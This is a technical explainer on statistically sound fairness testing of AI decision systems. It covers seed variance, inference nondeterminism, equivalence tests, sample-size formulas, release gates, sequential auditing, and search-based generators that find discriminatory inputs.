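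The spread of fairness gaps across the later epochs of one run closely matched the spread across 200 separate runs, so a team may be able to estimate the variation without retraining 200 times. But Ganesh and colleagues also showed that choosing the data order for one final epoch can make a model noticeably fairer or less fair, with little effect on overall accuracy. Fixing the order would remove much but not all of the variation, since the models that Qian and colleagues trained in identical order still differed.

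Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) found the same problem in a larger model. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, they adapted a speech-recognition system built on a language model of about two billion parameters six times, each with a different random seed. They then compared word error rates, roughly the share of words the system gets wrong, across groups of speakers. For Black speakers, the group the system served worst, the error rate varied by 4.68 percentage points between seeds. The usual 95% interval for a single run, which reflects only the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide. Yet on held-out recordings from the same source as the training data, the six models' error rates differed by only 0.04 points.

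When Ginjala and colleagues enlarged their accent test set from 2,333 recordings to 8,998, the interval for their measure of accent disparity became nine times narrower, but the spread between seeds hardly changed. More training data did reduce the seed's effect relative to that of audio compression, which they also varied. With 460 hours of training speech, the seed moved the fairness measures more than compression did in 23 of 30 comparisons, but with 960 hours it did so in only 6. Six runs give a rough estimate of spread, and the result depended on the attribute. The seed explained 85% of the variation in one ethnicity measure, while compression explained about 90% for gender and age.

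Some systems barely vary between runs. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) ran a bias-correction method for an early warning system with 20 seeds, and every group measure for gender and residency was identical across them. The group sizes in the data determine which group's predictions the method corrects, and the seed cannot affect those sizes. A team therefore has to measure run-to-run variance on its own system, because a figure from another system may be far too high or too low.

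### Stable groups and arbitrary individuals

Group measures may be similar in every trained model while the decisions about particular people are not. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, drew 101 random samples from the same training data and trained a model on each. They then calculated self-consistency for each person in the test set, which is the chance that two of the models agree about that person. If B<sub>1</sub> of B models say yes and B<sub>0</sub> say no, it is:

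self-consistency = 1 − 2B<sub>0</sub>B<sub>1</sub> / [B(B − 1)]

If 70% of the models would approve an applicant, self-consistency is about 0.58, so two models disagree 42% of the time, as two runs of the language model did. On COMPAS, a data set used to predict reoffending, about half the people had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter it was close to 0.5, which means two models would disagree about them roughly half the time. But the average differences in error rates between racial groups were small. A bank's model could pass a group fairness test in the same way, even if many of its refusals depended on which sample of past loans it was trained on.

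Cooper, Lee and colleagues then combined the models' predictions by voting and made no prediction where self-consistency was low. In nearly every task, the remaining predictions were close to fair by the usual measures, without any fairness technique. They concluded that much of the unfairness reported on these benchmarks may come from studying one or a few models. This seriously challenges earlier research, but the voting system leaves some cases undecided. With a threshold of 0.75, the simpler version would make no prediction for almost half of the COMPAS cases, which someone would still have to decide.

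### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position, it calculates a probability for every possible token. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the system always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same prompt always produces the same text.

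Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) sent a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a result. A computer may calculate (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> as 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) as 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its software may add numbers in a different order depending on the batch size. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the tiny difference that results can determine which one is chosen, and that choice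 affects the rest of the text. The answer to a test prompt can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

Hardware can also change test results. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. One model's accuracy on a small set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in a common 16-bit number format and zero in a 32-bit format. This was a reasoning model, which writes long working before it answers, so an early difference has more text in which to grow.

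A fixed seed makes the random draws repeatable at temperatures above zero, but it does not control these differences in calculation, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) adds that the differences shift the token probabilities themselves, so they may affect results at any temperature.

Operators can remove the dependence on batch size, but the model then runs more slowly. Thinking Machines Lab used software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size and got 1,000 identical answers, but a speed test on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a faster version with an average slowdown of about 34%. A bank that rents a model through an online service usually cannot change the server software, so it has to measure the variation on the service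 it will use. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, ran 500 cases twice at temperature zero to estimate its noise floor. But it ran them on a different service from the one it used for that model's main results, so the estimate may not apply to those results.

### What a fixed seed can hide

Fixed seeds help with debugging because they let a developer see whether a code change altered the result. But a repeatable result is only one of those the system could have given. Suppose the bank's test script sets a seed once, then draws separate random numbers for the man's application and the woman's. Every run with that seed will give the same pair of results, so 100 runs provide no more information than one. A developer who tried five seeds on the biased model above would have a 97% chance of finding at least one with a matching pair, and might save that seed in the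 test suite without meaning to cheat.

The same applies to training. A team that always trains with the same seed sees only one model and can't tell how much results vary across seeds. Choosing the seed with the best score on ordinary validation data isn't safe either. In the speech study by Ginjala and colleagues, the seed with the lowest error on familiar recordings had the highest error on a different collection.

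Testers can improve a fairness test by running it with many seeds and using the same seed for both members of each pair. If the system turns the same random number into a decision in the same way, the unbiased model gives the man and the woman the same answer every time, and the biased model gives different answers in 20% of pairs. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* pairs its comparisons by seed and also reports the noise floor.

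Repeating a prompt with new seeds misses instability that is not random, such as sensitivity to the order of the answer options. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) ran a bias audit twice with different shuffling seeds, and only 0.52% of 1.19 million decisions changed. When it reversed the order of the answer options, some of the models changed between 38% and 73% of their decisions.

### Does training variance matter once a model is fixed?

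The bank could object that the other models its training procedure might have produced are irrelevant, because it deploys only one classifier, with fixed weights, which gives the same applicant the same score every time.

The objection is right for judging that one classifier. If its approval rates for creditworthy women and men differ by four percentage points, other possible models do not change that gap. The tester still has to allow for chance in the sample of test cases. If the classifier approves exactly 90% of creditworthy women and 90% of creditworthy men, and the tester samples 200 of each, the measured gap will exceed five points in about 8% of tests. This is why the loan requirement includes a confidence level.

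The objection fails once the bank retrains, because the new model is another draw from the same process and the old model's test result does not apply to it. It also fails for claims about a method, such as a supplier's claim that its training technique reduces bias, because one good result may have been luck. Qian and colleagues suggest that teams could use this variation by training several times and keeping the fairest model. A bank that does this should test the chosen model on fresh applicants, because the winning score is probably partly due to chance.

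A deployed model is also less fixed than the objection assumes. *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) used language models to make yes-or-no predictions about income, employment, mortgage lending and hospital readmission. It kept the models, records, decision threshold and audit code the same and changed only how the computer ran the calculations. With strict 32-bit arithmetic, the smaller language model made the same 204,204 decisions on three processors as in a 64-bit reference run. A slightly less precise setting changed 41 decisions on one processor and 39 on another, but it changed no verdict in the main tests.

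Compressing numbers to 8 bits, a common way to make a model cheaper to run, had larger effects. In the employment task, the larger model selected 54% of people instead of 45%. The gap between men's and women's selection rates fell from 5.7 points to 4.2, so the model passed a five-point limit that it had failed at higher precision. But it failed again when Zhang and Chu made it select the same number of people as before, so the pass did not show that compression had made it fairer. At the thresholds they had set in advance, the only pass/fail verdicts that changed were already uncertain given the sample of test cases, and no four-fifths verdict changed under any configuration. Ordinary rounding is therefore a minor concern for a classifier that produces a single score, but a team should repeat its fairness test when it changes the number format, the serving software or the processor.

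The applicants can change while the model and the computer stay the same. In the earlier example, the loan system approved 62% of group A and 48% of group B. If a local employer closes and the creditworthy share of group B falls from 40% to 30%, the group's approval rate falls to 41%. The gap grows from 14 percentage points to 21, so a system that met a 15-point tolerance at release now fails it, even though its code, weights and seed are the same.

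## How much evidence does a fairness verdict need?

In the earlier example, the loan system approved 62% of group A and 48% of group B. Whether those rates justify a verdict depends on how many applicants they come from and on whether the bank wants to show that a gap exists, that the gap exceeds the tolerance, or that it is within it.

### From a requirement to a statistical test

Suppose the bank requires approval rates to differ by no more than 10 percentage points. A tester draws 200 applicants at random from each group, and the system approves 124 from group A (62%) and 96 from group B (48%).

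The tester first has to choose the unit of analysis, which is what counts as one observation. Here it is one applicant. If the tester instead ran a language model 20 times on each of 50 applications, they would have 1,000 outputs but still only 50 applicants. If the model nearly always gave the same answer to the same application, the 1,000 outputs would provide little more information than one output per applicant. Treating them as independent would then make the result look more than four times as precise as it is.

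The estimated gap is 14 points. Its standard error measures how far such estimates typically fall from the true gap. It depends on the approval rates p and the group sizes n:

standard error = √[p<sub>A</sub>(1 − p<sub>A</sub>)/n<sub>A</sub> + p<sub>B</sub>(1 − p<sub>B</sub>)/n<sub>B</sub>]

The standard error here is 4.9 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, so it runs from about 4 to 24 points. If the tester repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap.

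The last step is to compare the interval with the tolerance. The interval excludes zero, so there is good evidence of some gap. But it includes gaps of 5 points, which the bank accepts, and of 20 points, which it does not, so the tester cannot say whether the system meets the requirement. With only 50 applicants per group and the same approval rates, the interval would run from −5 to 33 points, and the gap would not be statistically significant.

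The method also works for other group measures. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) derive large-sample intervals for measures based on counts of right and wrong decisions. For equal opportunity, the formula above still applies, but n includes only creditworthy applicants.

The standard error has to suit the system, though. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, examined audits that use regression to compare insurance prices for people with similar risks. The usual standard error assumes random noise in each price, but a pricing algorithm typically gives the same driver the same quote every time. For 34 car insurers in Illinois, the corrected standard errors differed from the usual ones by up to a factor of 2.6, in either direction.

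### Why "no significant difference" is not a pass

An ordinary significance test assumes that the gap is zero and rejects that hypothesis only if the data would be unlikely under it, usually with a probability below 5%. If the bank treated every non-significant result as a pass, it could pass by testing fewer people, because the same approval rates fail with 200 applicants per group and pass with 50. Very large samples cause the opposite problem. With 100,000 applicants per group and approval rates near 50%, a gap of half a percentage point would be significant, although hardly anyone would set a tolerance that low.

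An equivalence test starts from the opposite hypothesis, that the gap is at least as large as the tolerance, and the bank has to produce evidence against it. Drug regulators have long used such tests to check that a generic medicine acts like the original. The usual version is two one-sided tests. One tests the hypothesis that group A's approval rate is higher by the tolerance or more, and the other tests the same hypothesis for group B. The system passes only if both tests reject their hypotheses at the 5% level.

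Knopov and Shvai (2026) show in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* that this is the same as checking that a 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the tolerance. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error in one direction. A system that breaks the requirement then passes at most about 5% of the time, which is the meaning of 95% confidence in the bank's requirement.

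This standard is hard to meet, even for a perfectly fair system. The earlier classifier approves exactly 90% of creditworthy women and of creditworthy men. With 200 of each in the sample and a tolerance of 5 points, the 90% interval extends about 4.9 points on each side of the estimated gap. The classifier would pass only if the measured gap were almost exactly zero, so it would usually get no verdict.

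Some testers try to fix the ordinary test by checking its power, the probability that it detects a gap of a given size. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes tests for AI agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps. Its method for checking that a new version is no worse than the old one accepts a non-significant difference if the test had enough power. This is better than ignoring power but weaker than an equivalence test. Suppose the old version succeeds in 90% of 214 runs and the new one in 85%, and the team wants to rule out a drop of 10 points. The test has 90% power to detect such a drop, and the observed difference is not significant, so the new version passes. Yet the 90% interval for the drop extends to just over 10 points, so an equivalence test would not rule out a 10-point drop.

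Who should bear the burden of proof depends on the claim. In *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023) suggest that an outside auditor, who may accuse a company of unfairness, should start by assuming that the gap is within the tolerance. They note that an internal team may prefer to start with the opposite assumption, because it wants to conclude that its model is fair. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) separate formal findings of a violation from early warnings. A formal finding needs strong evidence that the gap exceeds the tolerance, while an early-warning test accepts more false alarms to miss fewer violations. A bank could reasonably use an early-warning test to decide what to investigate and an equivalence test to decide what to release.

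### How many cases a test needs

The tester should work out the sample size before collecting data. Singh and colleagues give a formula for the total sample. With two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is:

n = (z<sub>1−α/2</sub> + z<sub>1−β</sub>)² × [p<sub>A</sub>(1 − p<sub>A</sub>) + p<sub>B</sub>(1 − p<sub>B</sub>)] / (gap − tolerance)²

Here α is the accepted rate of false alarms and 1 − β is the power. For a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, the z values from the normal distribution are 1.96 and 0.84. To detect a difference between approval rates of 55% and 50%, with a tolerance of zero, the tester needs 7.85 × 0.4975 / 0.05², or about 1,560 applicants per group.

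The distance between the true gap and the tolerance matters most, because the formula squares it. The tester needs about 195 applicants per group to show that a 14-point gap is not zero, but about 2,380 to show that it exceeds a 10-point tolerance.

The same arithmetic applies to passing an equivalence test. With a tolerance of 5 points and approval rates near 90%, a system with no gap needs about 620 creditworthy applicants per group for an 80% chance of passing. A system with a 2-point gap needs about 1,240, and one with a 4-point gap needs about 11,100. A team whose model has a gap just inside the tolerance may therefore never have enough data to show that it is.

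The required sample size also depends on the fairness measure. Equal opportunity compares only creditworthy applicants, so if 40% of a group is creditworthy, the tester has to sample an average of 2.5 applicants from it for each one who counts. For an income prediction model, Singh and colleagues calculated that a tester would need a total sample of 855 people to detect a 9-point gap in positive predictions and 1,379 to detect an 11-point gap in true positive rates. They also found that the most efficient way to divide the sample is to take more people from the group whose results vary more.

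### Small and intersectional groups

A company can usually find 1,560 women and 1,560 men, but perhaps not 1,560 people for every combination of sex, age and ethnicity. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) combines three yes-or-no attributes, one attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, which gives 2,592 groups before counting age. In the clinical benchmark used by *KAISEN* (2026), the median subgroup had 308 patients, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

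Some groups are too small for a statistical test to detect discrimination, however badly the system treats them. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a system refuses 90% of people overall, a group whose members are all refused needs at least 35 members for a test to find it significantly disadvantaged. In a simulation in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a test detected a planted 15-point gap in about 95% of runs when the group had 120 members, but in only about 9% when it had 5. The paper recommends calling such groups unresolved and reporting their size and raw gap. It suggests collecting more data, pooling similar groups, or adopting safeguards that do not depend on statistical significance.

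For small groups, the normal approximation behind the usual interval is unreliable. Ferrara and colleagues switch to a Bayesian method when any of the four counts (approvals and refusals, inside and outside the group) is below 30. The method starts with a prior distribution that treats all approval rates as equally plausible, updates it with the observed counts, and draws many pairs of rates from the result. The middle 95% of the differences between the rates forms a credible interval. If the bank approved 3 of 10 people in a group, for example, the same method would give a 95% credible interval for their approval rate of about 11% to 61%. The interval is wide because the group is small, and no statistical method can make up for the missing data.

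Ferrara and colleagues also compared their method with a fixed limit of 10 points on 20 random splits of the COMPAS reoffending data. For one small group, the fixed limit indicated unfairness in about half of the splits, while their test found no significant gap in any of them. However, a test with too little data will often give this result consistently.

Another remedy multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population, so noisy results for small groups count for less. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for the people whom fairness tests should protect. If the test allows a weighted gap of up to 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population has no protection.

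They also show how the burden of proof affects small groups. Suppose a model must be at least 70% accurate for every group, and it is right for 5 of the 10 people in one group. An "optimist" assumes the model is good enough until the data show otherwise, so the model passes because the upper confidence limit for this group is 76%. A "pessimist" requires the lower limit to exceed 70%, so the model fails because that limit is 24%. The optimist's rule could reward a company for not collecting data on a group it serves badly. Himmelreich and colleagues did not find this effect in 18 data sets, where the optimist's score generally rose with more data. But the extra data went into training and improved the models. A company that only enlarged the test set for a fixed, inaccurate model would not get that improvement.

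### Paired tests, permutation tests and the bootstrap

Testers can learn more from the same number of cases by pairing them. Suppose a tester runs 200 applications twice, once with the applicant listed as a man and once as a woman. The system approves 120 of the men's versions and 110 of the women's, a gap of 5 percentage points. If the tester treated these as two separate groups, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about −5 to 15 points. But the two decisions match in 186 pairs, while the system approves only the man's version in 12 pairs and only the woman's in 2. A paired calculation leaves out the differences between applicants, which affect both versions equally, and gives an interval of about 1 to 9 points.

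If sex had no average effect, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour the man or the woman. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would then occur about 1.3% of the time. This comparison, called McNemar's test, is useful for stochastic components and for requirements that limit the average effect. *Statistical inference for individual fairness* (2021) uses a similar design. It compares the model's error on each original case with its error on an altered version, then builds an interval from the average ratio of the two errors.

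A permutation test shuffles the group labels many times and recalculates the gap after each shuffle. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled gaps are at least as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The test works for any measure, but *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020) shows that the simple version has a serious flaw. It assumes that the groups are alike in every respect, whereas a fairness requirement usually demands only that one statistic be equal.

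DiCiccio and colleagues simulated a classifier that correctly identified 90% of positive cases in both groups. Each group had 200 people, with about 160 positive cases in one and about 40 in the other. A simple permutation test shuffles the group labels, which leaves about 100 positive cases in each group and makes the measured gap between their detection rates look more precise than it is. The test therefore raised a false alarm in 12% of simulations instead of the intended 5%. When they divided each gap by its own estimated standard error, a step called studentizing, the false alarm rate fell to 4.9%. They also tested FairTest, an open-source fairness testing tool whose permutation test omits this step. In one simulation with no correlation between age and the model's errors, FairTest reported a correlation 75% of the time.

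Even a correct permutation test of this kind only checks whether the gap is zero, so it can support a claim that a gap exists but cannot show that the gap is within the system's tolerance.

The bootstrap can produce the interval that an equivalence test needs. The tester draws a new sample of the same size from each group's results, with replacement, and recalculates the gap between the groups. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 90% of these gaps gives an approximate 90% interval. The tester should resample whole applicants, together with all the runs for each one, because the applicant is the unit of analysis. The bootstrap also needs reasonably large groups. In the simulation by DiCiccio and colleagues, a basic bootstrap raised false alarms 10.8% of the time.

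Teams with little data often use cross-validation, which splits the data into K parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the rest. In *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment* (2023), Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues repeated ten-part cross-validation with 10,000 different splits of a German credit data set and found that fairness scores varied more than accuracy. The models share most of their training data, so their results are correlated. Barrainkua and colleagues correct for this by dividing the combined counts by 1 + (K − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the results. With ten parts and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 predictions count as about 526 independent ones. They then calculate the probability that the difference between two algorithms falls within a "region of practical equivalence", the range of differences too small to matter in practice.

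### When the claim covers retraining

The intervals so far apply to one trained model. If the bank wants to claim that its training procedure produces fair models, it also has to allow for run-to-run variance. Knopov and Shvai separate the two sources of variation. For n trained models, each tested on its own sample, the variance of the average result is:

variance = (variance between trainings + variance from the test sample) / n

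Suppose the approval gap has a standard deviation of 3 points between trainings, and the test sample adds a standard error of 2 points. Testing one trained model then estimates the training procedure's average gap with a standard error of 3.6 points. A test set ten times as large reduces this only to 3.1, but ten trainings, each with a fresh test sample, reduce it to 1.1. If the bank tests all ten models on the same applicants, as most teams would, averaging may not remove the sampling error those models share, and the standard error may be as high as 2.2.

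Knopov and Shvai wanted to show that two training methods performed equally well on an image task, to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. With two training runs per method, they had about a 3% chance of showing this. An 80% chance would have required 12 runs per method, even if the methods were identical. The calculation applies to any score that varies between training runs, though their study did not concern fairness.

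Even if the average gap is within the tolerance, the next model's gap may not be. If the average gap is 2 points and the standard deviation across training runs is 3 points, about one model in six will exceed a 5-point tolerance.

### Many comparisons at once

The bank's equal opportunity requirement covers women and men, three age bands, and six combinations of sex and age, which makes 19 pairwise comparisons. If a tester runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level on a perfectly fair system, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%.

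The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% level by the number of tests. Holm's method, which Bhardwaj uses, is less strict but gives the same protection. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one is too large. The Benjamini–Hochberg method allows some false alarms but limits their expected share among all the groups it flags, so it suits a first search through many groups. Tang and colleagues combine it with their tolerance test for groups that do not overlap. Cherian and Candès use the bootstrap to calculate bounds for many groups together. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) notes that auditors can use these bounds to flag groups and to certify acceptable performance.

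A release that must pass every comparison needs no such correction for false passes. If the system violates the requirement for one pair of groups, it can pass only if the test for that pair wrongly passes it, which happens at most about 5% of the time. But requiring every pass makes a fair system more likely to be rejected, because it could fail any of the 19 comparisons by chance. For a system with no gaps and 90% approval rates to have an 80% chance of passing all 19, the bank would need about 1,270 creditworthy applicants in each of the six combined groups, or more than 7,600 in total.

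### A release gate with three outcomes

Many development teams use a release gate, an automatic check that blocks new software that fails it. The simplest fairness gate compares the measured gap with a single limit. Its results are unstable when the true gap is close to the limit. If the limit is 10 points, the true gap is 9 and the tester samples 200 applicants per group, about 42% of tests will fail even though nobody has changed the system. With 1,000 per group, about a third will still fail.

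A team can also easily defeat such a gate by accident. A system with a true gap of 14 points has about a 21% chance of passing with 200 applicants per group. If the team draws a new sample and retests after each failure, the chance of passing within three attempts is about 50%.

Huang and Hooker propose a gate with three outcomes. The system passes if the whole confidence interval is within the tolerance and fails if the whole interval is outside it. Otherwise the result is "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass. For the loan system with a 10-point tolerance, the verdict changes with the sample size even if the measured approval rates stay at 62% and 48%:

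| Applicants per group | 90% interval for the gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −2 to 30 points | Undecided |
| 200 | 6 to 22 points | Undecided |
| 1,000 | 10.4 to 17.6 points | Fail |

Bhardwaj's gate for AI agents works in a similar way. If the required success rate is at least 85% and an agent succeeds in 90% of its runs, the result is undecided after 50 or 100 runs and becomes a pass only at 200. Such a gate will mostly return "undecided" when the measured gap is near the tolerance. A small change in the gap may still move a result between "undecided" and "pass", but it won't turn a pass into a fail.

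The bank should set the whole requirement, the sample size and the method of calculating the interval before anyone sees the results. If the team chooses any of them afterwards, it can keep trying options until one passes, and the stated error rates no longer apply. If there are several comparisons, the release should pass only if all of them pass, and fail if any one fails after correction for multiple testing.

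The bank also has to decide in advance what happens to a release if the test is undecided. It could collect more data, up to a set maximum, and keep the old model in service if the result is still undecided. If a manager has the authority to release the new model anyway, the record should state that the test was undecided and who accepted the risk. Without such a rule, a team under deadline pressure will probably treat "undecided" as a pass.

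### Stopping early

Collecting more data after an undecided result and testing again can raise the chance of a false alarm. If a tester runs an ordinary significance test at five equally spaced points and stops at the first significant result, that chance rises from 5% to about 14%. Sequential tests account for repeated checking, so the tester can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

The classic version is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s. After each run, the tester updates the ratio of the results' probability under one hypothesis to their probability under another, and stops when the ratio crosses an upper or lower limit. Suppose an agent's success rate is either 90%, which is acceptable, or 80%, which is not. With a 5% chance of rejecting the good agent and a 10% chance of accepting the bad one, a test with a fixed number of runs needs about 100.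 Wald's test needs about 54 on average, whichever rate is true. If the true rate is about 85%, it needs about 80 on average, and an individual test may take much longer. A team on a fixed budget should set a maximum number of runs and treat a test that reaches it as undecided.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, designed a sequential test for systems already in use. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the system favours one group. Each time the auditor sees one decision from each group, the gambler's wealth changes:

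new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (decision for A − decision for B)]

An approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, and λ is the share of wealth the gambler stakes. With λ at 0.2, wealth grows by 20% when the system approves the applicant from group A and refuses the one from group B, and shrinks by 20% in the reverse case. If the approval rates are equal, the gambler gains nothing on average, and the chance that wealth ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 5%. An auditor who sees it reach that level can report a gap at the 5% significance level, however often they have checked. For approval rates of 62% and 48%, the best fixed stake is about 28% of wealth, and wealth would typically reach the threshold after about 150 pairs. The auditor does not know the best stake in advance, so Chugg and colleagues adjust the stake as decisions arrive. Reaching the threshold this way usually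 takes somewhat more pairs.

They extend the method to gaps within a tolerance, to unequal sampling of groups, and to models or populations that change over time. Later researchers have developed sequential tests for language models and for reports of harm to particular groups, according to *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026). Betting against a zero gap can reveal unfairness but can't show that a system passes. To show that, the bank has to bet against the hypothesis that the gap is at least as large as the tolerance, and win for each direction of the gap.

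## How do testers find inputs that expose discrimination?

The tests in the previous section start from a sample of applicants. But a single discriminatory instance breaks a causal fairness requirement, even if no sample contains it, so testers may have to search for inputs outside their data. Researchers have built programs called test generators to do this. Most work on tabular data, in which each person is a row of attributes such as income and age.

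### Why held-out data can miss discrimination

Teams usually test a model on records held out from training. These records rarely include two people who differ only in sex. A tester can copy each record, change the sex and run the model on both versions, but this still checks only the combinations of the other attributes found in the records. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) gives the number of possible inputs for one census data set with 19 attributes as 4.13 × 10<sup>15</sup>. *Contexts Matter* (Du and Chen, 2024) used 284,556 records from the census data, about one for every 14.5 billion possible inputs.

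Most of those possible inputs don't describe real people, but inputs close to real cases can also expose discrimination. In *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) took 1,000 Wikipedia comments that mentioned a country and replaced that country with others. A classifier that labels comments as toxic or harmless changed its label for 31 of them. When the researchers also replaced other words with similar ones, they found another 131 comments that exposed discrimination.

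### Random sampling

The simplest generator draws inputs at random. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou described one called Themis in *Fairness Testing: Testing Software for Discrimination* (2017). The tester gives Themis a list of the attributes and their permitted values, a confidence level and an acceptable error ε. Themis draws an input with every permitted value equally likely, runs the software, and runs it again with each other value of the sensitive attribute. If any output differs, the input counts as discriminatory. After r inputs, of which a share p were discriminatory, Themis calculates:

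error = z × √[p(1 − p)/r]

Themis stops sampling when the margin of error falls below the threshold ε. If 11% of inputs are discriminatory, it needs to test about 260 inputs to estimate that share to within five percentage points at 99% confidence (z = 2.58).

The stopping rule can end testing too early when discrimination is rare. If Themis has found no discriminatory input, p and the calculated error are both zero, so it stops as soon as it reaches its minimum sample size. With a minimum of 100 inputs, the true share of discriminatory inputs could still be as high as 3%. A tester who cares about rare cases has to set the minimum much higher.

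Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 programs that predict income or credit risk, trained on the public Adult census and German credit data sets. Twelve of the programs used published methods for avoiding discrimination. One was a decision tree trained not to discriminate by gender, and its rates of favourable predictions for women and men differed by only 0.52 percentage points. Yet changing the gender changed its prediction for 11.27% of inputs. The overall rates were close because the tree favoured women in some cases and men in others. Changing the race changed its prediction for 38.40% of inputs. For the programs with no fairness method, 10 of the 12 such percentages were below 1%.

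Themis can also look for the sets of attributes on which a program discriminates most. If changing race alone alters more than a given share of outputs, changing race or age must alter at least as many, so Themis can skip every larger set that includes race. This reduced the number of tests for causal discrimination by an average factor of 148, but a few programs account for most of that reduction. The geometric mean, which is less sensitive to extreme values, was 26.

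### Searching around each hit

Random sampling is slow when discriminatory instances are rare. If they make up 1% of possible inputs, 300 random draws have a 95% chance of including at least one, but the chance falls to 3% if they make up 0.01%.

Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay (2018), in *Automated Directed Fairness Testing*, presented a generator called Aequitas that makes better use of each hit. It relies on the fact that a model usually treats similar inputs similarly, so other discriminatory instances are likely to be near the first. Aequitas works in two phases:

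1. In the global search, it draws random inputs, tries every value of the sensitive attribute, and keeps the discriminatory ones.
2. In the local search, it starts from each of these, picks a non-sensitive attribute, and raises or lowers it by one. It tests the new input and then takes the next step from there, whether or not the input was discriminatory.

The simplest version chooses at random which attribute to change and in which direction. The semi-directed version learns which direction tends to expose discrimination for each attribute, and the fully directed version also learns which attributes to change.

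Udeshi and colleagues compared Aequitas with random generation on six classifiers that predict income, trained on about 32,000 US census records, with gender as the sensitive attribute. For a support vector machine designed to be fair, 70.32% of the inputs from Aequitas's fully directed search were discriminatory, compared with 3.45% of the random inputs. Aequitas found 10,000 discriminatory inputs for this classifier in 228 seconds, while random generation took 1,590 seconds. For an ordinary support vector machine, 1.22% of the inputs from the directed search were discriminatory, compared with 0.18% of the random inputs.

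### Following the gradient

Testers who have access to a neural network's internals can calculate its gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with each input. In the simplified loan system below, the gradient shows which changes would bring a refused applicant closer to approval. Near the boundary between approval and refusal, a small advantage for one sex can change the decision.

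Zhang and colleagues built a generator called ADF on this idea. Like Aequitas, it has a global and a local phase. In the global phase, it starts with a real record and changes the sensitive attribute to create the version whose output differs most from the original's. It then moves each non-sensitive attribute one step, in the same way for both versions, if their gradients for that attribute point in the same direction. It repeats this until the two versions get different results, up to ten times.

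A small example shows how this works. Suppose the bank's model uses income band, years in employment and account age, each from 0 to 9, and calculates:

score = 2 × income + 3 × years + 0.1 × account age + 2 if the applicant is a man

The bank approves any applicant who scores at least 30. The model discriminates only when a woman's score is at least 28 but below 30, which is true of 60 of the 1,000 combinations. Random sampling would need about 17 draws on average to find one. ADF starts with an applicant whom the bank refuses and follows the gradient, which is positive for all three attributes:

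| | Income | Years | Account age | Woman's score | Man's score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 4 | 2 | 18.2 | 20.2 | Both refused |
| Step 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 23.3 | 25.3 | Both refused |
| Step 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 28.4 | 30.4 | Only the man approved |

The search finds a discriminatory instance in two steps here, but it does not always succeed. If the applicant had started in income band 4, the woman's score would have risen from 20.2 to 25.3 to 30.4, and the search would have skipped the discriminatory range. ADF therefore starts from many records.

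In the local phase, ADF uses the gradient in the opposite way. To keep the two decisions different, it mostly changes the attributes that affect the score least. In the example, it would choose account age 92% of the time. All ten values of account age give a discriminatory instance, so the search quickly goes from one instance to ten, all with the same cause.

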